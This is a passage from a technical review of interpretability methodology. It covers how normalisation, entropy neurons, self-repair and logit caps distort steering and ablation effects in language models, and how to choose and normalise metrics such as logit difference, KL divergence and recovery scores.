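- v has no component along r. A large random vector comes close, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, but it still adds a small push of unpredictable sign.
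- g is the same on every prompt. The length of h varies between prompts, and so does its angle to v, so one vector can halve some logit differences and barely affect others.
- The model adds no fixed bias after normalising. Some models do, and that part of the logit difference doesn't shrink. If the bias contributes −2 to a difference of −10, halving the rest gives −6, not −5.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the same relation for ablations. They note that a ratio of only 1.02 changes a 10-logit difference by 0.2, which is not negligible when an attention head that contributes 1 logit already counts as important. Ablation usually has the opposite effect to adding a large vector. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shrinks the residual stream and scales up the remaining logits.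 They tested this on the 2 per cent of tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most to the correct answer. Replacing the head's output with its output from unrelated text scaled up the logits on 91 per cent of those tokens, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

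*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured g while changing one or two neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 when the neurons' values were within their natural range, and between 0.89 and 1.16 when the values were pushed well beyond it. A factor of 1.08 would move a logit difference from −10 to −10.8. These are small interventions, and a steering vector with the same norm as the residual stream would have a much larger effect.

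The normalisation factor can also distort estimates of a single component's effect. Researchers often use a shortcut, calculating the component's direct effect on the logits while holding the factor at its original value. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared this shortcut with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect (95 per cent interval 30 to 66 per cent). They measured the correct token's logit, so the error may be different for a logit difference. They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 that divide by a fixed number instead of by the size of the residual stream. In those versions the error is zero, and shrinkage through normalisation can't occur.

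### Entropy neurons

Some neurons appear to regulate confidence through the normalisation step. Earlier work on GPT-2 found neurons in the final layer with unusually large output weights but little apparent influence on any particular token, and named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions close to zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. Their output therefore adds to the size of the residual stream without favouring any token. The normalisation step then divides the residual stream by a larger number, which moves all the logits closer together and raises entropy.

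To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the normalisation factor change and once holding it fixed. They did this for six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, on 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the factor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the most probable token.

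One of the six neurons is especially active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict and the model is confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by exact copies. When they held this neuron at its average activation from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70 per cent. Entropy fell by up to 20 per cent on naturally occurring repetitions. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when a confident prediction is right and greatly reducing it when the prediction is wrong.

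An intervention elsewhere in the network can change logit differences through these neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled an induction head, an attention head that helps the model continue repeated sequences, the hedging neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. Disabling the head should have two opposing effects on the logit difference. The model loses evidence for the repeated token, which lowers the difference, and the neuron shrinks the logits less, which enlarges whatever difference remains. The second effect is larger on prompts where the difference was already large. The scaling factor g also varies with the baseline because the neuron is most active when the model is confident, so a single value of g won't describe every prompt.

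Later work mostly supports this account. Baroni and colleagues found that the same neurons are inactive in their versions of GPT-2 without the variable normalisation factor, as the proposed mechanism requires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found similar evidence using sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many separate features. Some of the features that align with dimensions the unembedding ignores shifted entropy far more than random features did, apparently through normalisation, but others had a negligible effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up the link with induction heads by examining whether entropy neurons help control how much a model copies from its prompt.

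Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each model and found that most were the same before and after post-training, with very similar weights. That comparison covers only the weights, so the neurons could still fire more or less strongly after post-training.

### Self-repair

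When a researcher ablates a component, later components often change their output and partly restore the original answer. This effect, called self-repair, makes the change in logit difference smaller than the ablated component's own contribution.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for changes to earlier ones in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers that added more to the answer's logit than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit but lowered it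 less when the output of the attention layer that raised it was replaced.

This second process doesn't require any component to detect the damage. Suppose an early component adds 2 logits to an answer, and a later one subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the early component adds, in this case 1.4. Ablating the early component removes both the 2 and the −1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6, and the later component appears to have repaired 1.4 logits of damage.

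Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four models whether short statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the answer. They then moved those neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, and measured how 81 later components responded. In 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed in proportion to the signal removed, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. Straight lines fitted at three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), whereas a component that switched on only after serious damage would have shown a flat stretch followed by a rise. The result covers one task and one answer position, and the linear fit fails once the neurons go well beyond their natural range.

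Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, but the amount varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single explanation. For some heads, the contribution before ablation hardly predicted the change after it. They estimated that normalisation repaired about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but treated the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

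Ahmad and colleagues put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Rushing and Nanda counted the rescaling of the correct token's entire logit, which can be large compared with one head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the change in three compensating components was due to rescaling. Normalisation can have little influence on each compensating component and still noticeably change the total.

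Compensation can also occur without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when the previous layer writes more strongly. They suggest this is one reason steering needs such large vectors. If so, the two mechanisms compound each other, because increasing the steering strength to overcome the correction also increases the shrinkage from normalisation.

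Self-repair can distort the ranking of components even when they are all tested on the same prompts and so share a baseline. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, primary attention heads normally supply the name, and backup heads take over if the primary heads fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored both groups by how much the logit difference fell when they patched each one alone. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. When the researchers also held selected downstream components at their original values to stop them from compensating, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

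### Does compensation vary with confidence?

None of these studies directly tests whether self-repair is stronger on prompts where the model is more confident, but there are reasons to expect some relationship. The part of self-repair due to normalisation is proportional to the existing logit difference, so it must be larger in absolute terms when that difference is larger. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B suppress the top token, and there may be more suppression for an ablation to remove when earlier layers support that token strongly.

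The results of Ahmad and colleagues suggest a different pattern for the remainder, in which the proportion repaired should be the same at every baseline if each later component cancels a fixed fraction of the signal it receives. An ablation would then understate a component's contribution by the same percentage on every prompt, which would distort comparisons between components but not between prompts. However, they fitted their lines to averages over many prompts, which could hide a difference between confident and unconfident prompts. They also point out that ablating with zero or an average removes a different amount of signal on each prompt. If that amount is related to confidence, compensation will be too, even when the fraction repaired is constant.

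The closest we have to a direct comparison is between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The overall true/false signal was between a seventh and a third as large in the base versions of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen as in the tuned versions. In base Mistral, compensating components restored 24 to 25 per cent of the signal that the intervention destroyed, compared with 8 to 11 per cent in the tuned model. The corresponding figures were 22 to 27 and 9 to 10 per cent for Qwen, and 11 to 13 and 6 to 9 per cent for Gemma. Compensation was therefore proportionally larger in the less confident model in all three families. But instruction tuning changes the weights as well as the confidence, so this is weak evidence about what happens across prompts within one model. A better test would remove a fixed amount of signal from the same component on prompts sorted by their baseline logit difference.

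### Capped logits

Some models limit how large a logit can get. As Dang and Ngo note, Gemma 2 passes each raw logit x through the function

capped logit = 30 × tanh(x / 30)

which is nearly the identity for small x and levels off at 30 and −30. The function always increases with x, so it never changes which token is on top. It does change how much of an intervention gets through. A small change in x is multiplied by 1 − tanh²(x/30), which is 1 at x = 0, 0.90 at x = 10, and 0.53 at x = 25. A token with a raw logit of 25 therefore receives only about 53 per cent of a small push.

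Suppose the raw logits of "yes" and "no" are 15 and 25. The raw difference is −10, but after the cap the logits are 13.9 and 20.5, and the difference is −6.6. Adding 3 to the raw logit of "yes" raises the capped difference by 2.2. Adding 3 to the raw logit of "no" lowers it by only 1.5, because "no" is closer to the cap.

The cap's effect on a logit difference depends on the values of the logits as well as the difference between them. Raw logits of −5 and 5 also differ by 10, but after the cap the difference is still 9.9. Two prompts with the same raw logit difference can therefore have quite different odds between the answers. An intervention that raises every raw logit equally would not change the probabilities in an uncapped model, but here it brings the probabilities closer together if it moves the logits towards the cap. A researcher who has the capped logits can recover the raw ones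 exactly by inverting the cap function, and should state which ones the results use.

As Ahmad and colleagues pushed their neurons further, each extra step reduced the true/false difference on true statements by less. The reduction per step fell from 2.85 logits to 0.54 in Gemma and from 5.26 to 2.17 in Qwen. Qwen has no cap, so the flattening has a cause other than the cap.

### Telling the mechanisms apart on a plot

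A scatter plot with one point per prompt helps distinguish these mechanisms. The horizontal axis shows the logit difference before the intervention and the vertical axis shows it afterward, so prompts whose logit difference did not change lie on the diagonal.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | A line parallel to the diagonal, above or below it | The change is the same at every baseline |
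| Larger residual stream | A line flatter than the diagonal, crossing it near zero | The slope matches g, calculated from the sizes before and after |
| Smaller residual stream, as after many ablations | A line steeper than the diagonal, plus a shift for the contribution removed | Fixing the normalisation factor restores a slope of 1 |
| Entropy neurons | Flatter if they become more active and steeper if less, possibly bending at confident baselines | Holding the neurons at their original values removes the effect |
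| Self-repair | Points closer to the diagonal than the ablated component's own contribution predicts | Holding later components fixed moves the points further away |
| Logit cap | Smaller changes for tokens with raw logits near the cap, and scatter among prompts with equal differences | The pattern disappears when the plot uses raw logits |

Self-repair is the hardest to recognise, because an important component that other components strongly compensate for can produce the same plot as a minor component with no compensation. Telling them apart requires a separate measurement of the component's own contribution.

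Real interventions often both shift the logit difference and shrink it. If v adds 3 logits towards "yes" before normalisation and also doubles the size of the residual stream, the new logit difference is half of (D + 3). A baseline of −10 becomes −3.5, +3 stays at +3, and +8 falls to +5.5. The line still has a slope of 0.5 but now crosses the diagonal at +3 instead of zero. A regression of the new values on the old ones can separate the shift from the shrinkage, but only if the baselines vary enough. If every prompt starts near −10, halving the logit difference produces the same cluster of points around −5 as adding 5 to it.

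## Choosing and normalising a metric

Every output metric depends on the baseline in some way, so the best choice varies with the question. The table lists common questions, each with a main metric and a second one that helps to detect the main metric's most likely error.

| Question | Main metric | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a component favour one known answer over another? | Logit difference | Log-probability of each answer |
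| Does it favour one set of answers over another? | Difference in total probability | Log-odds between the two sets |
| Does an intervention change anything in the output? | KL divergence | The parts of KL inside and outside the answers |
| Will the model write something different? | Probability if sampling, argmax flips if always taking the top token | Logit difference |
| How much of the original behaviour does a patch restore? | Recovery score | Raw change, and the gap it is divided by |

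### Logit difference for two known answers

Logit difference suits an experiment with one right answer and one specific wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree. They argue that because the residual stream is a sum, a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not to a probability. They imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1 whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the baseline. Logit difference also cancels out any component that makes all names more likely, which is useful if the question is how the model chooses between two names.

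This argument assumes that a component's effect stays roughly the same when other components change. Patching one site at a time generally can't test that, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), which proposes intervening on two heads together. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the John and Mary task, changing an upstream head while holding a downstream head's output fixed altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The assumption holds well in this one much-studied circuit, but normalisation and self-repair can make it fail elsewhere.

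A logit difference can improve because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted prompt usually leaves the model confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial success. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", and the corrupted run gives "Rome" a logit of 12, "Paris" a logit of 6 and 50,000 other tokens a logit of 0. If a patch halves every logit, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" rises from −6 to −3. But the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.0019 to 0.0004, and that of "Rome" from 0.76 to 0.008.

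Reporting each answer's log-probability reveals this error, because both log-probabilities fall in this case. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference alongside the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers for 160 prompt pairs in a Qwen3 model.

### How probability changes the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, was the first systematic study of how metrics and corruption methods affect patching results. One experiment re-examined a claim that GPT-2 XL processes facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the final token of a landmark's name. Zhang and Nanda took 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted the subject by replacing it with a similar one or by adding Gaussian noise to its token embeddings. They then restored the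 clean MLP outputs in windows of five adjacent layers. For each metric, they summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, the two metrics rank the positions differently. The patches are the same in both columns, so these differences come entirely from the metric.

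The shape of the softmax is a likely reason. If the logit difference starts at −4, a patch that adds 4 logits raises the probability by 48 percentage points, while a patch that adds 1 logit raises it by 3. The first patch's effect is four times as large in logits but about 16 times as large in probability. Measuring probability therefore exaggerates the advantage of whichever site comes closest to restoring the answer on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the resulting plots as "overly sharp".

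Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the probability of the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they measured probability and corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, the threshold for a negative effect was −0.027. But the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used either logit difference or KL instead.

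When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with Gaussian noise, the correct name still had a probability of 0.13, and they could detect both harmful heads by measuring changes in that probability. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005, and they could detect the heads with logit difference but not with probability. They recommend against using probability as a metric for this reason. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run would avoid starting near zero, but the probability could then start near 1, where disabling a harmful head can't raise it much.

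Logit difference can also give incomplete results. On the same task, each combination of metric and corruption missed some heads that earlier work had identified. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a later study in which no single combination recovered the whole known circuit.

### Later tests of the advice

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, adopted logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared logit difference with two simpler metrics, the logits of the clean and corrupted answers, and found no significant difference in the information flow they revealed. This suggests that the choice among these logit-based metrics matters little, but all three avoid the softmax, so the comparison doesn't show whether probability or KL would give similar results.

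Different metrics can give very different results for the same ablation. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), ablating a group of heads in Pythia 1B changed the model's loss by 1.95 standard deviations relative to control ablations, but lowered the correct token's logit by 52.5 standard deviations. Both figures depend partly on how much the controls vary, so neither is an effect size. In another model, a change in loss of 36 standard deviations looked huge partly because the controls barely varied. The paper advises checking first that all the metrics move in the expected direction, then reading the correct token's logit, accuracy and loss in that order.

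The correct token's logit is a risky main metric because it also changes when an intervention shifts every logit equally. Subtracting the average logit, or the logit of a plausible alternative token, removes this problem.

Some tasks have many right answers. For prompts where any year later than the given one is correct, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all valid two-digit endings and subtracts the total for the invalid ones. It also reports probability differences where the target's probability varies widely across prompts, since the logit difference between two tokens can be large even when the model is unlikely to produce either.

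Unlike the difference between two logits, a difference between sums of logits can change when no probability does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a metric for grammar tasks that adds the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural verbs. If the list has three singular verbs and two plural ones, adding 1 to every logit raises this score by 1 but leaves every probability the same. Averaging the logits within each set fixes this, but still gives a very rare verb as much weight as "is". The logarithm of the ratio of the two sets' total probabilities avoids both problems and equals the ordinary logit difference when each set has one token.

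### KL when there is no single right answer

KL divergence compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so it suits open-ended prompts and searches for side effects. In patching experiments, researchers often measure it from the clean run's distribution, in which case a successful patch lowers it.

KL can also help evaluate a proposed circuit. If a circuit includes half the components that support the right answer and none that oppose it, its logit difference can match or exceed the full model's. KL penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction, though as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also counts variation that may be irrelevant to the task.

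*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how often KL ranks circuits wrongly. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same automated method had found for the same task. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score behaved worse on held-out prompts. A researcher who selects circuits by KL should therefore also test them on the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

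Very confident baselines cause a different problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used KL to estimate how far models relied on shortcuts when answering. After reinforcement learning had made one model's answers nearly deterministic, the estimate depended strongly but non-monotonically on entropy. The paper used gradient-based metrics instead in this low-entropy range.

### Splitting KL into its parts

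A single KL value doesn't reveal which tokens moved. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, split it exactly into three parts. Let m be the target mass of the answers. Then

KL(p‖q) = K_mass + m × K_answers + (1 − m) × K_rest

K_mass measures the shift in probability between the answers as a group and all other tokens. K_answers is the KL among the answers alone, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 in both distributions, and K_rest is the same for the other tokens. K_answers and K_rest are each weighted by the baseline mass of their group.

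Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.735 and "Paris" 0.245, which together make up 98 per cent of the probability. "The" has 95 per cent of the remaining 2 per cent. The table compares three possible interventions, each changing only one thing.

| What changes | K_mass | m × K_answers | (1 − m) × K_rest | Total KL | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" and "Paris" swap probabilities | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 0.538 | 2.2 |
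| Target mass falls from 0.98 to 0.50 | 0.595 | 0 | 0 | 0.595 | 0 |
| "the" falls from 95% to 5% of the remainder | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0 |

Swapping the cities and moving half of the probability to other tokens produce similar KL values, though only the swap changes the model's preference between the cities. The change to "the" is large within its group, with a K_rest of 2.65 nats, but the group's weight of 0.02 reduces its contribution to 0.053 nats. On a prompt like this, a low KL is poor evidence that an intervention has no side effects on other tokens. Reporting K_rest separately would reveal such effects, although they would affect at most about one sampled token in 50.

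When the target mass is 0.008, as in the earlier example where the model was likely to continue with "the" or "a", KL instead measures almost entirely changes among tokens other than the answers. The same swap between the cities contributes only 0.004 nats, while the same rearrangement of the other tokens contributes 2.63 nats.

If the reference distribution puts all its probability on the answers, m is 1 and the formula reduces to K_answers minus the logarithm of the model's target mass. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to compare models with an ideal predictor of random symbols. On a task with four possible symbols, Qwen2.5-14B gave the symbols a total probability of 0.84 after four examples and over 0.99 after 256. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1 would leave out a penalty of 0.17 nats in the first case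 and almost nothing in the second.

The parts can also move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues rescaled one patch so that its effect outside the answers, K_rest, matched that of a reference patch, on 40 prompts where Gemma 2 2B chose between "himself" and "herself". The match succeeded on all 40 prompts, but the average gap between the two patches' effects on the logit difference grew from 0.089 to 0.139 logits.

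### Probability and flips when behaviour counts

Probability is the right metric for measuring how often a model will produce a particular answer when sampling from the unmodified distribution, while argmax flips suit a developer who always takes the top token.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend discrete metrics such as flips and accuracy mainly for confirming a hypothesis, for example that a complete candidate circuit can do the task. These metrics are less useful for finding components, because several may contribute while only one pushes the answer over the threshold. In an example with GPT-2 medium and the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the correct answer jumped when the patch reached about layer 15 but did not reflect any of the other changes. The answer's probability jumped around layer 17 and soon levelled off, although the logit difference rose only modestly at that layer.

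Reporting a logit difference alongside the flip rate shows how close the prompts that did not flip came to flipping. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses both to study how models state their confidence in words. It subtracts the average logit of nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the model's original choice, and also counts how often the top token changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run. A result is stronger if the metrics agree, particularly if they depend on the baseline in different ways. Researchers should still choose a main metric before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one shows the largest effect.

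### Recovery scores

A recovery score expresses the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Zhang and Nanda normalise every logit difference in this way, and benchmarks such as *MIB* use a similar ratio to score whole circuits.

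The score makes results from different prompts look comparable, but it depends on the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A patch that adds 0.5 logits scores 250 per cent if the gap is 0.2 logits and 10 per cent if it is 5. If the corruption helps slightly, so that the gap is −0.2, the same patch scores −250 per cent. Small gaps also magnify numerical error. A discrepancy of 0.125 logits, within the range Yavuz found between computing settings, shifts the score by 63 percentage points when the gap is 0.2 and by 2.5 points when it is 5.

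If each score is the change in logits divided by the prompt pair's gap, a few pairs with small gaps can dominate the average. Suppose a patch adds 0.5 logits on each of 100 prompt pairs, 80 with a gap of 5 and 20 with a gap of 0.2. The first group scores 10 per cent and the second 250 per cent, so the mean score is 58 per cent, which describes neither group. Dividing the mean change by the mean gap gives 12 per cent, because this avoids dividing by the small gaps individually.

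*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) takes this safer approach. It divides the average gain from an intervention by the average gain from a reference patch, and checks that the reference gain stays positive in all 2,000 resamples of the prompts. Even a ratio of averages can become unstable if the average gap is close to zero. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses logits instead of percentages to report a control experiment with scrambled inputs, because the clean and corrupted runs were nearly identical.

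Normalising a probability does not remove the distortion introduced by the softmax. If a yes/no logit difference is −5 in the corrupted run and +5 in the clean one, a patch that brings it to −2 recovers 30 per cent of the logit difference but only 11 per cent of the probability. A patch that brings it to +2 recovers 70 per cent of the logit difference and 89 per cent of the probability.

When a change in a logit is normalised, the denominator has to be a difference as well. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* divides the fall in the clean answer's logit by the logit's original value. A fall of 2 from a logit of 20 scores 10 per cent, but adding 10 to every logit in both runs would lower the score to 7 per cent without changing any probability.

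### Scores below 0 and above 1

Negative scores can be informative because they may show that a patch pushed the model further from the clean answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports them unchanged. Replacing them with zero would also bias averages upward. If a useless component scores +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, its average is 0, but replacing the negative scores with zero raises it to 0.15.

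Scores above 1 can be real or indicate a fault. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied physics problems on which adding an irrelevant number made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less confident in the correct answer. They disabled four attention heads and measured the fraction of the drop in log-probability that this reversed. The average was 1.870, because disabling the heads often left the model more confident with the irrelevant number than it had originally been without it. Capping each problem's score at 1 reduced the average to 0.969. Both averages are worth reporting, since the uncapped one shows that the intervention overshot and the capped one measures how completely it reversed the drop.

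By contrast, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) treats scores of about 1 or more in StableLM-2 as a sign of faulty patching code, partly on the grounds that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1. The overshoot in Qwen is a counterexample. The high scores at every layer are better evidence of a fault, because a single patch at the first layer could not have supplied the computation done in later layers.

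### Filtering pairs with small gaps

Many researchers remove prompt pairs with small gaps before they calculate recovery. Chlon and colleagues kept 229 of 256 pairs when they tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses an internal count of earlier symbols to predict the next one. Their patches at one layer restored about 88 per cent of the logit difference, but this estimate applies only to the pairs they kept.

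The size of the cut-off matters as much as having one. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) reports that none of its samples had a gap below one millionth. This rules out division by zero, but the scores can still be unstable. A gap of 0.01 would pass, and dividing a change of 0.5 by that gap would give a score of 5,000 per cent.

Other filters depend on whether the model's answers are correct. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) kept the 84 of 100 mathematics problems that the model solved in their clean form, while *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) kept only pairs on which the corrupted run gave a wrong answer. Together, these conditions ensure that the answer changes between the runs, but the logit difference can still change very little. A pair whose logit difference goes from +0.1 to −0.1 passes both tests with a gap of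 only 0.2.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) excludes near-ties because small numerical differences between graphics processors could change the selected answer. The study began with 489 multiple-choice questions and nine persuasive messages for each, or 4,401 pairs per model. Keeping only the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly left 1,179 pairs per model. For a pair to remain, the model also had to switch from the correct answer to the one the message promoted, and its chosen option had to be at least 0.10 more probable than any other in both runs. The same gap in probability can correspond to very different gaps in logits, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 are only 0.2 logits apart, while 0.11 and 0.01 are 2.4 apart.

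Filtering makes recovery scores more stable, but it also changes the baselines in the sample. Requiring a large gap tends to select prompts on which the model is confidently right in the clean run, confidently wrong in the corrupted one, or both. A shift of fixed size recovers a smaller fraction of a large gap and is less likely to flip the answer. The physics study's average of 1.870 comes from 20 strongly sensitive problems, and Mishra and colleagues note that recovery becomes unstable when the original drop is small, so the average may not hold for mildly sensitive problems.

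A filter that depends on each model's own answers can also undermine comparisons between models. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, the four models started with the same 1,179 candidate pairs but ended with different questions and messages. Differences in their recovery scores could therefore come from the retained prompts as well as from the models. Using only the pairs that pass the filter for every model would remove this difference, but might leave a much smaller sample.

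A gap filter needs only the clean and corrupted outputs, so researchers can apply it before running any patches. Fixing the cut-off before patching prevents the results from influencing which pairs remain. The raw change in logits needs no such filter, so researchers can report it for every pair, along with the baseline logit differences of the kept and dropped pairs.

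## Choosing prompts and token positions

Researchers can't set a model's confidence directly, but they can choose the prompts and the token positions where they measure the output. They can make both choices before running any intervention, because the baseline distribution comes from the unmodified model. These choices need more care the better the baseline predicts an intervention's effect. Two studies measured the baseline and the effect at many positions and found a clear relationship between them, though part of it follows from how they scored the effect.

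### Steering before and after a model commits to an answer

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, steered Llama-3.2 3B Instruct while it reasoned step by step through multiple-choice questions. During such reasoning, a model's next-token distribution gives little information about its final answer. They therefore estimated an outcome distribution at each token, meaning the probability of each final answer given the text so far. They took the most probable alternatives to that token, let the model continue several times from each one, and weighted the resulting final answers by the probability of the text that led to them. Analysing a single solution this way requires generating millions of tokens.

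In their main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10 per cent profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The right answer is B, a 3 per cent profit. Llama correctly calculated the cost as 25.00, but then wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and answered D, a 3 per cent loss. The outcome distribution moved abruptly from B to D at the word "loss", the 114th token.

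Zur and colleagues made a vector for steering towards B by subtracting the average activation over 500 solutions that ended in other answers from the average over 500 that ended in B. They used the token position and layer at which this vector best separated held-out solutions, with about 80 per cent accuracy. For each token of the original solution, they generated 10 continuations, adding the vector at that token and at every later one. The success score was the share of continuations ending in B minus B's probability in the unsteered outcome distribution.

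Success was relatively high until token 114 and then dropped to nearly zero. Across token positions, the log of the success score correlated with the log of B's baseline probability at 0.57. Three other questions showed similar drops, and the average correlation over all four was 0.64.

The data from Zur and colleagues support the claim that steering towards an answer works better where that answer is already fairly likely. This is narrower than their conclusion that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain of the final answer. Suppose a question has four options and the target has a probability of 0.01. The other three might have 0.33 each, for an entropy of 1.14 nats, or one of them might have 0.99, for an entropy of 0.06 nats. Adding 2 to the target's logit raises its probability to 0.07 in both cases, so the entropy makes no difference.

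Four questions is also a small and unusual sample. Zur and colleagues kept only questions on which the most common answer appeared in four to six of 10 trial generations, so the study can't show how steering works on questions that the model answers confidently from the start. Measuring 200 tokens from one solution also doesn't provide 200 independent observations. If the outcome distribution shifts once, the solution provides little more than a comparison between two baselines.

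The success score would drop sharply even if steering were equally strong at every token. The table shows the effect of a constant push of 2 logits towards the target answer, scored in the same way.

| Baseline probability of target | Probability after the push | Success score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.085 |

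At low baselines the score is about six times the baseline probability, so the two form a nearly straight rising line on logarithmic axes. We should therefore expect a positive correlation from the softmax alone. The observed correlation is much weaker than a perfect line would give, but 10 continuations give only a rough measurement. If none of the 10 ends in B, the true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent.

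Subtracting the base rate probably didn't create the correlation. If the baseline estimate is too high, the success score is too low, so estimation errors tend to weaken a positive relationship. However, the subtraction does limit the maximum score, so even perfect steering from a baseline of 0.9 scores only 0.1.

Other things besides the baseline change along a solution. After token 114, the text contains the word "loss", which every later token can attend to, and steering has to overcome its influence. A later start also leaves fewer tokens to steer, but that number falls gradually, so it can't explain an abrupt drop. Sampling far more continuations per token and measuring the change in log-odds would show whether the effect of steering itself weakens once the model has committed.

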